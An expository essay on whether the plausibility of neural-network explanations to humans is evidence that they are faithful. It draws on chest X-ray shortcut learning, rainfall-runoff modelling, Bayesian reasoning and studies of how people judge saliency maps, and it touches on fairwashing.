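# Plausibility to humans as a test of explanations of neural networks

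## What plausible and faithful mean

Interpretability research, or explainable AI (XAI), tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A modern network holds millions or billions of numbers that no person chose, so researchers give simpler accounts of it, called explanations, in words, pictures or diagrams. People often accept an explanation because it makes sense to them, for example when a picture highlights the part of an X-ray that a doctor would examine, or when a label fits the examples shown with it. The plausibility of an explanation is how convincing people find it, given what they already believe. Its faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process by which the network reaches its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and researchers disagree about how far plausibility is evidence of faithfulness. Hydrologists have argued over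 a similar problem for decades, because a model of a river can match the measured flow while misrepresenting how water moves through the land.

### Networks and the explanations people give of them

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a network that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia, the input is the brightness of every pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then sums and adjusts the results and passes them on. The last layer gives the output, here an estimated probability of pneumonia. The numbers computed in between, which differ from image to image, are the network's internal activity. During training, an automatic procedure sets the weights by comparing the output with the right answer on thousands of images and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that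 reduces the error. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used a network with 6,963,081 such adjustable numbers in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers, but would learn almost nothing from them about why one patient's image got a high score.

Explanations of networks come in several forms, and five of them matter most here.

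- A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output; over an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. On an X-ray, the map might glow over the lower left lung.
- A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some piece of information from a network's internal activity. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 probes at successive depths of an image network and trained each one to predict, for instance, whether the patient had a collapsed lung.
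- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites internal activity as a few active units out of many, which people then label by looking at the inputs that activate them. If a unit responds to X-rays with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, a researcher might label it "wiring", a name borrowed here from a concept in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026).
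- A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular behaviour. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, picked out one of 144 attention heads, components that set how strongly a network draws on each patch of an image, and described it as a detector of the text that hospitals stamp in the corner of X-rays.
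- A language model, which is a network that generates text, can produce an account of itself in ordinary sentences. If a doctor asks why it flagged an X-ray, it might answer that the lower left lung looks hazy.

An explanation may be well supported for one part of a network and still be wrong about the whole. The attention head that Muhumuza and Kalenzi found weighted the top-left corner more than twice as heavily as the centre in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. Painting over the text there shifted the head's weight towards the lungs, which suggests that it responds to the text. They then switched the head off in a network that others had trained for diagnosis. The diagnosis changed in 10 of the 200 images, and it changed about as often where the head had favoured the corner (4.9%) as where it had not (5.2%). When they switched off two more heads as well, the rates were 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza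 and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information. That may be so, but the results fit equally well with a diagnosis that never depended on the text.

### A model of a river

A rainfall-runoff model estimates the flow of a river from the weather over its catchment, the area of land that drains to one point on the river. A common design treats the catchment as a few linked stores of water, such as snow, soil and groundwater. Rain fills the soil store; some of that water evaporates, some seeps down into the groundwater and the rest runs off into the river. How much water the soil can hold, and how fast the groundwater drains, are free parameters, which nobody can measure directly for a whole catchment. Hydrologists therefore calibrate the model: they adjust the parameters until the simulated flow matches the flow that a gauge has recorded. A standard score for the match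 is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which J. E. Nash and J. V. Sutcliffe proposed in 1970:

NSE = 1 − Σ(Oₜ − Sₜ)² / Σ(Oₜ − Ō)²

Here Oₜ is the observed flow at time t, Sₜ is the simulated flow and Ō is the mean of the observations. Suppose a river runs at 2, 4, 9 and 5 cubic metres per second on four days, with a mean of 5, and a model simulates 3, 4, 7 and 5. The squared errors add up to 5 and the squared deviations from the mean to 26, so the NSE is 1 − 5/26, or about 0.81. A perfect simulation scores 1, a model that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0.

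Calibrating a hydrological model is like training a network, because both fit parameters to known outputs. In both fields, the score measures only the outputs, not how the model produces them. The NSE is calculated only from flow, so a model can score 0.81 with water in the wrong stores. Often many parameter sets score about equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality.

### The definitions

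The usual definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on networks that process language. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a large review of how researchers evaluate explanations, uses "coherence" for plausibility and "correctness" for faithfulness. Other papers use "fidelity" or "persuasiveness", and some never specify which property they are evaluating.

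Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with a system that adds a text generator to an existing model. The generator learns from explanations that people wrote, so it produces similar ones, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who consults a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation of how the program reached it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

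Faithfulness is harder to pin down than the short definition suggests, because it requires some way to compare an explanation with a "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, and reconstructed three assumptions behind the tests that researchers were using:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same process. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
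2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its process is similar on them. Explanations of near-identical cases should therefore agree.
3. Some parts of an input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Deleting the parts with the highest scores should then change the output.

All three assumptions are open to doubt. The first looks especially strong, because two networks could produce the same output for every image through different computations. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions without endorsing them all, and note that the third had already drawn justified criticism.

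They also object to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation is simpler than the network, so it leaves something out and will diverge from the network on some inputs. Anyone who searches long enough will therefore find a counterexample to any method. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which inputs. A saliency method might be faithful enough for models that judge the tone of film reviews but not for models that answer questions.

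### An X-ray classifier and four explanations

A network can score well on chest X-rays for reasons that no doctor would accept. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Because of this gap, ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on both sets reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

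Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from either institution. Heat maps of its decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the token. On NIH images, an average of about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so the token was one clue among many. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) similarly found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals.

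With a made-up classifier, simpler than any of these, we can know whether each explanation is true. The classifier adds six points when an image has Hospital A's label in the corner and one point when there is haze in the lower lung, and it reports pneumonia at five points or more. An image from Hospital A with the label and a little haze scores seven, so the classifier reports pneumonia. Here are four explanations of that result, sorted by whether they are true and by how plausible a radiologist would find them.

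| | Looks right | Looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "The haze added one point." | "The corner label added six points." |
| Unfaithful | "The haze added six points." | "The collarbone added six points." |

The statement about the corner label gives the main reason for the result, but it looks absurd because a label cannot cause pneumonia. A saliency map that correctly showed the label's influence would highlight a patch with no anatomy in it. A researcher judging the map by eye might well conclude that the saliency method was broken, when the fault lies in the classifier.

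The explanation "The haze added six points" would please the radiologist, but it is false. Someone who believed it would expect the classifier to work at any hospital, since lungs are much the same everywhere. But at a hospital without the label, a patient with obvious haze would score only one point, and the classifier would miss the case.

The explanation that is both faithful and plausible is still incomplete. The haze did add one point, but a doctor who hears only that will not learn where the other six came from. Nauta and colleagues treat completeness as a separate property from correctness, describing correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". The remaining explanation, about the collarbone, is wrong and looks wrong, so judging it by eye happens to give the right result.

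Which column of the table a statement belongs in depends on the reader. An engineer who knows the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals would find the explanation about the corner label entirely believable, and might suspect it first. The statement would then move from the right-hand column to the left, even though the classifier hadn't changed. Its plausibility depends on how well it fits the reader's beliefs, so it can change from one reader to another while its faithfulness, which depends on how well it fits the network, stays the same.

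Real saliency maps are rarely as clear-cut as these statements. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, maps for one classifier highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart, along with monitor wiring, tubes and written annotations. Depending on whether they are inclined to trust the classifier, readers can point to the lungs or the wires in such a map to support their view.

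### Understanding an explanation, and getting some use from it

An explanation is understandable if its intended readers can grasp its account of the network. "The corner label added six points" is as easy to understand as anything in the table, so an explanation can be understandable without being plausible. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) makes this argument with a network that distinguishes bees from flies. A heat map over the flower, captioned with the flower's features, lets a reader follow how the network arrived at "bee", although nobody would identify an insect by the plant underneath it.

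Pinto and Paquette, in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, take the opposite view, that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible. Their case is strongest for heat maps without captions. When such a map highlights scattered patches, a reader may not be able to tell which feature it refers to. Highlighting a familiar region, such as a lung, avoids this problem. But the claim seems too strong as a general rule. Pinto and Paquette themselves write that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model, and a reader could hardly draw that conclusion without understanding the explanation.

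Usefulness is different from both plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that answers questions and highlights words in the text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept more of the correct answers and do better at their task. The highlights are useful but false by design, because the highlighted words had nothing to do with the answer. A complete record of the arithmetic in a network with seven million weights, on the other hand, would be an accurate explanation but a useless one.

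Pinto and Paquette argue that a useful explanation must be both intelligible and reasonably faithful. The invented system is a counterexample if the user only wants to know when to accept an answer. Their requirement is much more convincing for an engineer who wants to repair the network, because the highlighted words would lead the engineer to change the wrong part. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on the task, and measuring how well people perform with explanations does not by itself measure faithfulness.

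### How researchers judge plausibility, and how often

Most judgements of plausibility are informal. A researcher looks at a saliency map or a list of examples under a label, finds it sensible and puts it in the paper. The alternative is to collect human annotations in advance and compute how well the explanation overlaps with them. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of squares or pixels marked by both the person and the explanation, divided by the number marked by at least one of them.

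Suppose an X-ray is divided into 25 squares. A radiologist marks six squares of lung as the site of the disease, and a saliency map also highlights six squares. In the grid below, R stands for squares that only the radiologist marked, M for squares that only the map highlighted, and B for squares in both sets.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · |
| 2 | · | · | · | · | · |
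| 3 | · | R | R | · | · |
| 4 | · | B | B | M | · |
| 5 | · | B | B | M | · |

Four squares belong to both and eight belong to at least one, so the IoU is 4/8, or 0.5. A map that highlighted only the hospital's label, in squares a1 and b1, would share nothing with the radiologist's region and score 0. If the classifier relies on the label, the faithful map gets the lowest possible score and the unfaithful one gets 0.5. The IoU also depends on the researcher's choice of cut-off, because a saliency map gives every square a score and only squares that score high enough count as highlighted. If a stricter cut-off left only b5 and c5, the overlap would be two squares out of six and the IoU would drop to 0.33.

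The pointing game avoids the cut-off by checking only whether the map's peak falls inside the human reference region. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applied it to 520 findings in chest X-rays. The peak fell inside the reference region 57.5% of the time for the better of the two networks and 38.1% for the other. Radiologists who marked a single point for the same findings hit the region 88.8% of the time, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect score from a map.

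Neither measure shows whether the network's answer was right. Chapagai and colleagues measured how far each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether correct positive findings had more concentrated maps than false alarms. For the same better-localising network, the AUC for telling the two apart was 0.484 at the hospital that supplied the training images, which is no better than guessing, and 0.618 on images from Hanoi. The network's confidence did better in both places, with AUCs of 0.646 and 0.685.

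*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* points out that computed scores of this kind are a narrow stand-in for what people find convincing. A radiologist judges an explanation using much more than an outline of the diseased area. But the scores are repeatable and take little effort to compute, and researchers use them often. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a new explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, 181 of these papers included a quantitative evaluation, and 68 of those (37.6%) used plausibility as a criterion, more than used any of the review's eleven other criteria.

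A third of the 312 papers, about 103, offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a handful of examples that look reasonable. If these count as informal appeals to plausibility, they bring the total to about 170 papers, somewhat more than half. This is a rough estimate for a period that ended in 2020, and Nauta and colleagues saw the share of purely anecdotal papers fall over those years.

Practitioners also choose between explanations in this way. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, five of whom had never used explanation methods in their work. Each saw five pairs of feature attributions for a network that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. When the two attributions in a pair disagreed, the participant said which one to rely on and why. In 32% of cases, the reason was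 that one explanation matched intuition better; one participant thought it "unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". In 33%, participants chose a method for its theory or for how recent its paper was, and in 23% because they considered it the usual choice for data in tables. Later papers cite the first figure as 32% of the practitioners, but these are probably percentages of answers, since 33% and 23% of 25 people are not whole numbers.

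## The argument from looking right to being right

The practitioners who preferred the explanation that matched their intuition were making an inference: the explanation looks right, so it probably describes what the network does. People seldom spell this inference out. It needs something like four premises:

1. A network that performs well probably uses reasons like ours, meaning that its output depends on the features of the input that a knowledgeable person would rely on.
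2. A wrong explanation would seldom look right.
3. The people judging an explanation would notice if it were wrong.
4. Nobody picked the explanation for looking right, or trained a program to make it look right.

Any of these can fail for a saliency map that highlights a hazy patch of lung. The network might depend on the hospital's label instead. The saliency method might highlight large, high-contrast shapes in every image, whatever the network does with them. The radiologist might approve any map whose bright area falls inside the chest. Or the researcher might have looked through forty maps and published the best one.

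### The inference in numbers

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a plausible appearance is worth. Let F mean that an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, and L that it looks right to the person judging it. Then

P(F | L) = P(L | F) × P(F) / [P(L | F) × P(F) + P(L | not F) × P(not F)]

P(F) is the prior probability that the explanation is faithful, assigned before anyone has looked at it. P(F | L) is the probability that it is faithful given that it looks right.

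Suppose that 30 of every 100 explanations from some method are faithful, and that 80% of those, or 24, look right. If 10% of the 70 unfaithful ones, or 7, also look right, then 24 of the 31 explanations that look right are faithful. Learning that an explanation looks right therefore raises the probability that it is faithful from 0.30 to 0.77. But if 60% of the unfaithful ones, or 42, look right, the probability rises only to 24/66, or 0.36. The two cases differ only in how often unfaithful explanations look right, and a researcher who has no independent way to identify unfaithful explanations cannot tell which case applies.

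| Faithful explanations that look right | Unfaithful explanations that look right | Belief after seeing a plausible explanation (prior 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.77 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.07 |

These percentages are invented, but they show what each premise contributes. If networks use reasons like ours, faithful explanations will usually look right, so the percentages in the first column will be high. In the last row, the network relies on something strange, such as hospital labels, so its faithful explanations mostly look wrong. A plausible explanation of that network is probably false.

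The other premises keep the second column low, so that few wrong explanations look right. Researchers have investigated how often wrong explanations look right by applying interpretability methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. How many of these errors judges catch depends on their knowledge and care. Even a low rate of convincing errors gives little protection if someone generates many explanations and shows only the most plausible ones.

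### Background knowledge as evidence

Scientists treat fit with existing knowledge as evidence, along with simplicity and other virtues. If a student reports that water boiled at 60 °C in an open beaker at sea level, the instructor will suspect the thermometer, and will nearly always be right. A radiologist who rejects an explanation based on the collarbone is reasoning similarly. People also rely on plausibility when they explain things to each other. Jin, Li and Hamarneh, in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, describe a "validity assumption" in human communication, which is that a convincing explanation suggests the conclusion is probably true. They consider this assumption reasonable between people but deny that current explanation methods satisfy it.

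The X-ray differs from the beaker because the radiologist knows about lungs but is judging an explanation of a network, whereas the instructor's knowledge and the student's report are both about boiling water. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that the prior knowledge people use to judge explanations is independent of the model, whose true mechanism need not be plausible. Plausibility can still be some evidence, however, because the two are not completely independent. The network learned from images of the same lungs that radiologists study, and often from labels that radiologists supplied.

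The best argument that this connection is close comes from the philosophy of science. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are approximately true and that the things they describe, such as electrons, exist. Hilary Putnam defended this view as "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Scientific theories have accurately predicted things nobody had yet observed. This would take extraordinary luck if the theories were far from the truth, so it is more reasonable to conclude that they are roughly true. Satellite navigation, for example, relies on predictions from the theory of relativity, and its success is a good reason to believe the theory.

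Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this no-miracles argument to neural networks. A trained network resembles a theory because it condenses a lot of data into a smaller object that makes predictions about new cases. When those predictions are very good, it would be a miracle if nothing inside the network corresponded to the structure of the world. If a pneumonia network has captured the real structure of pneumonia, an accurate explanation of the network should mention things that doctors recognise.

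The general argument has considerable force, but one way of formalising it commits the base-rate fallacy, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention in a note. Suppose that 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones would succeed, but that only 100 theories in 10,000 are true. Then 95 true theories and 495 false ones succeed, so a successful theory has only a 16% chance of being true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to a later formal version by Dawid and Hartmann that avoids the fallacy. For networks, the corresponding question is what share of all the ways to score well on the training data resemble a doctor's way, which we can't answer from a high score alone.

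The no-miracles argument also supports a weaker conclusion than the premise needs. A network's success suggests that it has captured some structure in its data, but that structure may not be the one a doctor has in mind. In the training data that Zech and colleagues used, the hospital predicted pneumonia, so a network that learned to recognise hospitals would have captured real structure. That would explain its success on new images from the same two hospitals, even if it had learned little about lungs. The argument is much stronger when a network succeeds in conditions that break such accidental connections, but the network that Zech and colleagues trained did markedly worse on images from Indiana.

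The structure might also be real but unfamiliar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss "alien concepts", which matter to a network's computation but which no human could understand. They conjecture that important alien concepts are rare or absent, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, but they leave arguing for it to future work. Even if the conjecture is true, an accurate explanation might not look right at first sight. They allow for concepts that people could learn with effort and good teaching, and an explanation that used such a concept would look strange to anyone who hadn't learned it.

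They also use the no-miracles argument a second time, to support particular explanations of a network. Here they define faithfulness strictly: an explanation must predict the network's internal activity at each layer, not just its final output. They also require evidence that the activity represents what the explanation says it does, which involves three conditions:

- The activity must carry the information in question, so that a probe could read it.
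- The network must use the information, so that removing it harms performance.
- It must be possible to mislead the network by inserting activity taken from a different input.

If an explanation meets all these requirements, they argue, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were badly wrong. They think one example qualifies, an explanation of how a small network performs modular arithmetic (the kind used to add hours on a clock), and they note that other published explanations do less well layer by layer. This is a good argument for believing an explanation, but all its evidence comes from prediction and intervention, so a researcher who had that evidence would not need to ask whether the explanation looked right.

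### Objections to the idea that networks use our reasons

In a critique of plausibility first published in 2023 and last revised in May 2025, Jin and colleagues mainly argue that human explanations are not the ground truth for explanations of a network. It makes sense to compare a network's diagnosis with a radiologist's because both describe the patient, but an explanation of the network's decision describes the network. Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope or an MRI scanner, which should show what is there whether or not it matches expectations. People and networks have different knowledge and reach decisions differently, so an accurate explanation of a network may differ from any explanation a person would give.

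This seems right, and it rules out using overlap with a radiologist's outline as a measure of faithfulness. But something can be evidence without being the ground truth, like a witness's statement about a robbery. Jin and colleagues need a further argument to show that plausibility provides no evidence about faithfulness.

Jin and colleagues argue from a causal diagram in which the network and the explanation method together produce an explanation. Comparing the explanation with a human one gives the plausibility score, and comparing it with the network gives the faithfulness score. Once the explanation is fixed, nothing in the diagram connects the two scores, so they are conditionally independent. Jin and colleagues conclude that plausibility "cannot serve as an effective indicator" of an explanation's faithfulness.

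The conclusion doesn't follow. Many good indicators are independent of the thing they indicate once a third quantity is fixed. Diabetes raises blood sugar, and a test strip changes colour in response to the sugar. At a given sugar level, the colour provides no further information about diabetes, but the strip is still useful because the person reading it doesn't already know the sugar level. Similarly, plausibility and faithfulness could be correlated across many explanations even if they were independent for each one.

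The diagram also has no path from human knowledge to the network except through the explanation, although Jin and colleagues themselves write that the ground truth for a network is the real world, human knowledge or both. Radiologists learned about pneumonia from patients, and the network learned from images of patients and from labels that people assigned. If the diagram includes that shared source, the scores can be related even for a fixed explanation, because an explanation that matches what doctors know is somewhat more likely to match what the network learned. How much more likely depends on how the network was trained, so we can't determine it from a diagram.

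Another of their arguments is more successful. A plausibility score depends on both the network and the explanation method, so a high score alone doesn't show which of them is responsible. They illustrate this with two medical tasks, grading brain tumours and classifying knee lesions in MRI scans. They trained five networks for each task, which averaged 89% accuracy on brains and 70% on knees, and compared twelve explanation methods by how much of each heat map fell inside the lesion a person had outlined. The maps were significantly more plausible for brains, and the rankings of the methods on the two tasks were only moderately correlated.

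The networks for brains were more accurate and their maps scored higher for plausibility, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to count in favour of plausibility. If researchers already knew that a method was faithful, a plausible map would show that the network had learned to rely on the lesion. Without that knowledge, they can't tell whether the network is good or the method tends to highlight lesion-like regions anyway.

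A more basic reason to doubt that successful networks use our reasons is that most tasks can be done in several ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often look inside networks because success at a task does not show how the network performs it. The paper adds that behaviour can still help if researchers look beyond overall scores, for example by studying unexpected errors in unusual cases, since different procedures tend to fail in different cases. Removing the hospital's label, for instance, would expose a network that relies on it. Researchers therefore need to find out whether a given network uses reasons like ours before they rely on that claim to justify an explanation.

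### Whether people notice

Even if networks often produce convincing wrong explanations, a careful and knowledgeable judge might catch them. The largest experiment described here suggests that people are poor at a closely related task. Kim, Meister and colleagues, in *HIVE* (2022), ran 19 studies with 950 participants, whom they recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each study tested one explanation method on one task, with 50 participants. There were four methods:

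- GradCAM draws a heat map over the image after an ordinary network has made its prediction.
- BagNet is a network that gathers evidence from small regions of the image and adds it up, so its heat map is part of the calculation.
- ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with typical patches that it stored during training.
- ProtoTree makes similar comparisons one after another, following a branching series of decisions.

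In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a prediction and its explanation, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the species names and chose birds that non-experts find hard to tell apart, so that people would have to rely on the explanation. Someone guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Incorrect predictions that people believed | Ratio |
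|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |

The ratio in the last column serves the same purpose as the ratio between the first two columns of the Bayesian table, where 80% against 10% gave 8. Here the best method's ratio was 1.37. With that method, someone who thought a prediction had a 0.50 chance of being correct, and then learned that a typical participant found it convincing, should raise that probability to about 0.58. With GradCAM, it would rise to 0.52. Results were similar on photographs of everyday objects, where people believed 55.2% of incorrect predictions with GradCAM and 64.4% with BagNet.

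Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes or has just been told. To reduce it, they designed a second task in which participants saw four possible predictions for the same bird, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought correct. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. When the network's own prediction was correct, participants chose it 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the network was wrong, accuracy fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Jin and colleagues suggest showing users an alternative prediction with its explanation to make them more vigilant. The results of Kim and colleagues' second task suggest that this may help users much less when the network is wrong, which is when they need help most.

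Both tasks asked whether a prediction was correct, not whether its explanation was faithful. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer could be entirely convincing. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can judge faithfulness when they asked participants which of four classes the network had predicted. This should have been easy for BagNet, which always predicts the class whose heat map has the highest total, so participants only had to find the map with the most red. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when the network was right about the bird and 30.0% when it was wrong. If people cannot work out what a network predicted from an explanation that is part of its calculation, they are unlikely to notice when a less direct explanation is false.

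This result doesn't show that experts would do as badly. The participants had little experience of machine learning, and the study was designed to prevent them from using any knowledge of birds. The defence of plausibility relies on this kind of domain knowledge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal study would involve experts and a real application.

Jin and colleagues report data from an earlier study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 MRI scans of brain tumours. For each scan, the surgeon graded the tumour as high or low, saw the network's grade with a heat map, and then gave a final grade. The surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions in which the surgeon's final grade matched the network's, and 3.82 for the 95 in which it didn't.

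Jin and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a network's advice. The difference persisted after they accounted for how easy each scan was. The effect could also run at least partly the other way. A surgeon might find a map for "high" more convincing because they had already graded the tumour as high. Either way, the data concern agreement and do not show whether surgeons could recognise an unfaithful map.

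An experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani came closer to a direct test of deception. According to Jin and colleagues, 47 law students trusted an unfair program for making bail decisions more after seeing explanations that concealed its unfairness. The students knew more about bail than most people, but they could not use their legal knowledge to work out what the program was doing. The explanations deceived them by making the program appear to rely on considerations that a lawyer would find legitimate.

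It matters in practice whether people can tell good advice from bad. Jin and colleagues prove that if the plausibility of explanations is unrelated to whether the network is correct, a person working with the network cannot do better than whichever of the two is more accurate. Their model is simple: the person accepts the network's answer with some probability that depends on plausibility, and otherwise answers independently. Say the person is right 80% of the time and the network 90%. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, the person accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate a, and the accuracy of the pair is

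0.9a + 0.8(1 − a)

which can never exceed 0.9. To beat the network, the person must accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones, and by a large enough margin. Someone who accepted 95% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones would reach 94%. With the acceptance rates that Kim and colleagues measured for GradCAM, 72.4% and 67.2%, the same pair would reach only 88%, worse than the network alone. The surgeons or radiologists in a hospital might well discriminate better than that, but a designer cannot assume it because they find the explanations convincing.

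### Picking the explanation that looks best

So far, the judge has been looking at an explanation that nobody chose for its appearance, but researchers often choose which explanations to publish by how they look. Nauta and colleagues note that many papers rely on a few examples, which researchers may have cherry-picked. Cherry-picking can make an unfaithful method look good even if most of its explanations look wrong.

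Suppose each map from an unfaithful saliency method independently has a 30% chance of looking right. The chance that ten maps all look wrong is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so 97% of the time the researcher will have at least one that looks right to print. A faithful method whose maps look right 80% of the time will almost certainly produce one too. A reader who sees only the best map therefore learns almost nothing about whether the method is faithful. If the reader thought beforehand that the probability was 30%, it rises only to 31%.

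If the researcher had picked one map at random before looking at any, and it looked right, belief would have risen to 0.53. If the researcher had reported all ten and eight looked right, belief would have risen to about 0.99, provided that the maps are independent of one another, because an unfaithful method would rarely produce so many. Selective reporting therefore wastes evidence the researcher already has, and publishing the full set, or a random sample from it, is an easy remedy. This remedy does not help if the method's errors are convincing nearly every time.

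The damage is different when explanations succeed or fail independently. A researcher might label ten units of a sparse autoencoder and publish only the labels that look right. If each label has a 30% chance of being faithful, and faithful labels look right 80% of the time and unfaithful ones 30% of the time, each published label has a 53% chance of being faithful, however many others the researcher discarded. The selection instead misleads readers about how much of the network the researcher can explain.

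Researchers also select whole methods for their plausibility. Jin and colleagues warn that this increases "misleading explanations", their term for convincing explanations of wrong predictions, whether or not the explanations are faithful. They applied 16 methods to five networks that graded brain tumours, using 74 test scans for each network. Methods with more plausible heat maps on average also produced more misleading explanations, and the correlation was high.

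This result is less damaging than it sounds. The networks' predictions were the same for every method, and about 39 of the 370 were wrong. A method that concentrates its maps on the tumour will do so for many of the wrong predictions as well as the right ones, so some increase in misleading explanations is almost inevitable, even if the more plausible methods are also the more faithful. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 methods differed in faithfulness. Five of the more faithful ones showed the same tendency, but these were too few for a statistical test.

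The finding does show that plausibility is a poor guide to whether the network is right unless something connects the two. Jin and colleagues report an earlier analysis of two medical tasks in which explanations of correct and incorrect predictions did not differ significantly in plausibility. In another, on brain tumours, plausibility had a correlation of around 0.3 to 0.4 with the probability the network gave to the right answer. They recommend using plausibility only as a step towards a measurable purpose, such as helping users find mistakes, and choosing methods whose explanations look less plausible when the network is wrong.

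### Training explanations to look right

Selection chooses among existing explanations. Optimisation goes further by adjusting a program until its explanations look right. Some researchers would regard this as a legitimate aim. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, includes agreement with human expectations among the qualities an explanation should have, partly because it makes people more likely to accept the explanation.

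The effect of optimising for plausibility depends on which part of the system changes. Jin and colleagues distinguish two main cases. If the explanation method is faithful and cannot be adjusted, training for plausible explanations has to change the network, and may teach it to use features that people use. For example, a network that gets a lower score whenever its map highlights the hospital's label might learn to rely on the lungs instead. But if the network is fixed and only the explanation method can change, training makes the explanations look better without changing the network. The text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg described, which learned to imitate human-written explanations, is an example of the second case.

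Explanations of a fixed program can be made to hide unfairness in this way, a practice known as fairwashing. Many explanation methods build a simple model that imitates the program's decisions, and several different imitations may be about equally accurate. For example, a lender's program might use applicants' ethnicity. If ethnicity and postcode are closely related in the lender's city, a rule based on postcodes might reproduce nearly all of the program's decisions without mentioning ethnicity. According to Jin and colleagues, studies that optimised explanations for both accuracy and fairness found explanations that scored high for accuracy but varied in how fair they made the program appear. Someone who wanted to hide the unfairness could choose one that made the program look fair, and its accuracy score would not reveal this, because the score only measures how well the explanation's decisions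 match the program's.

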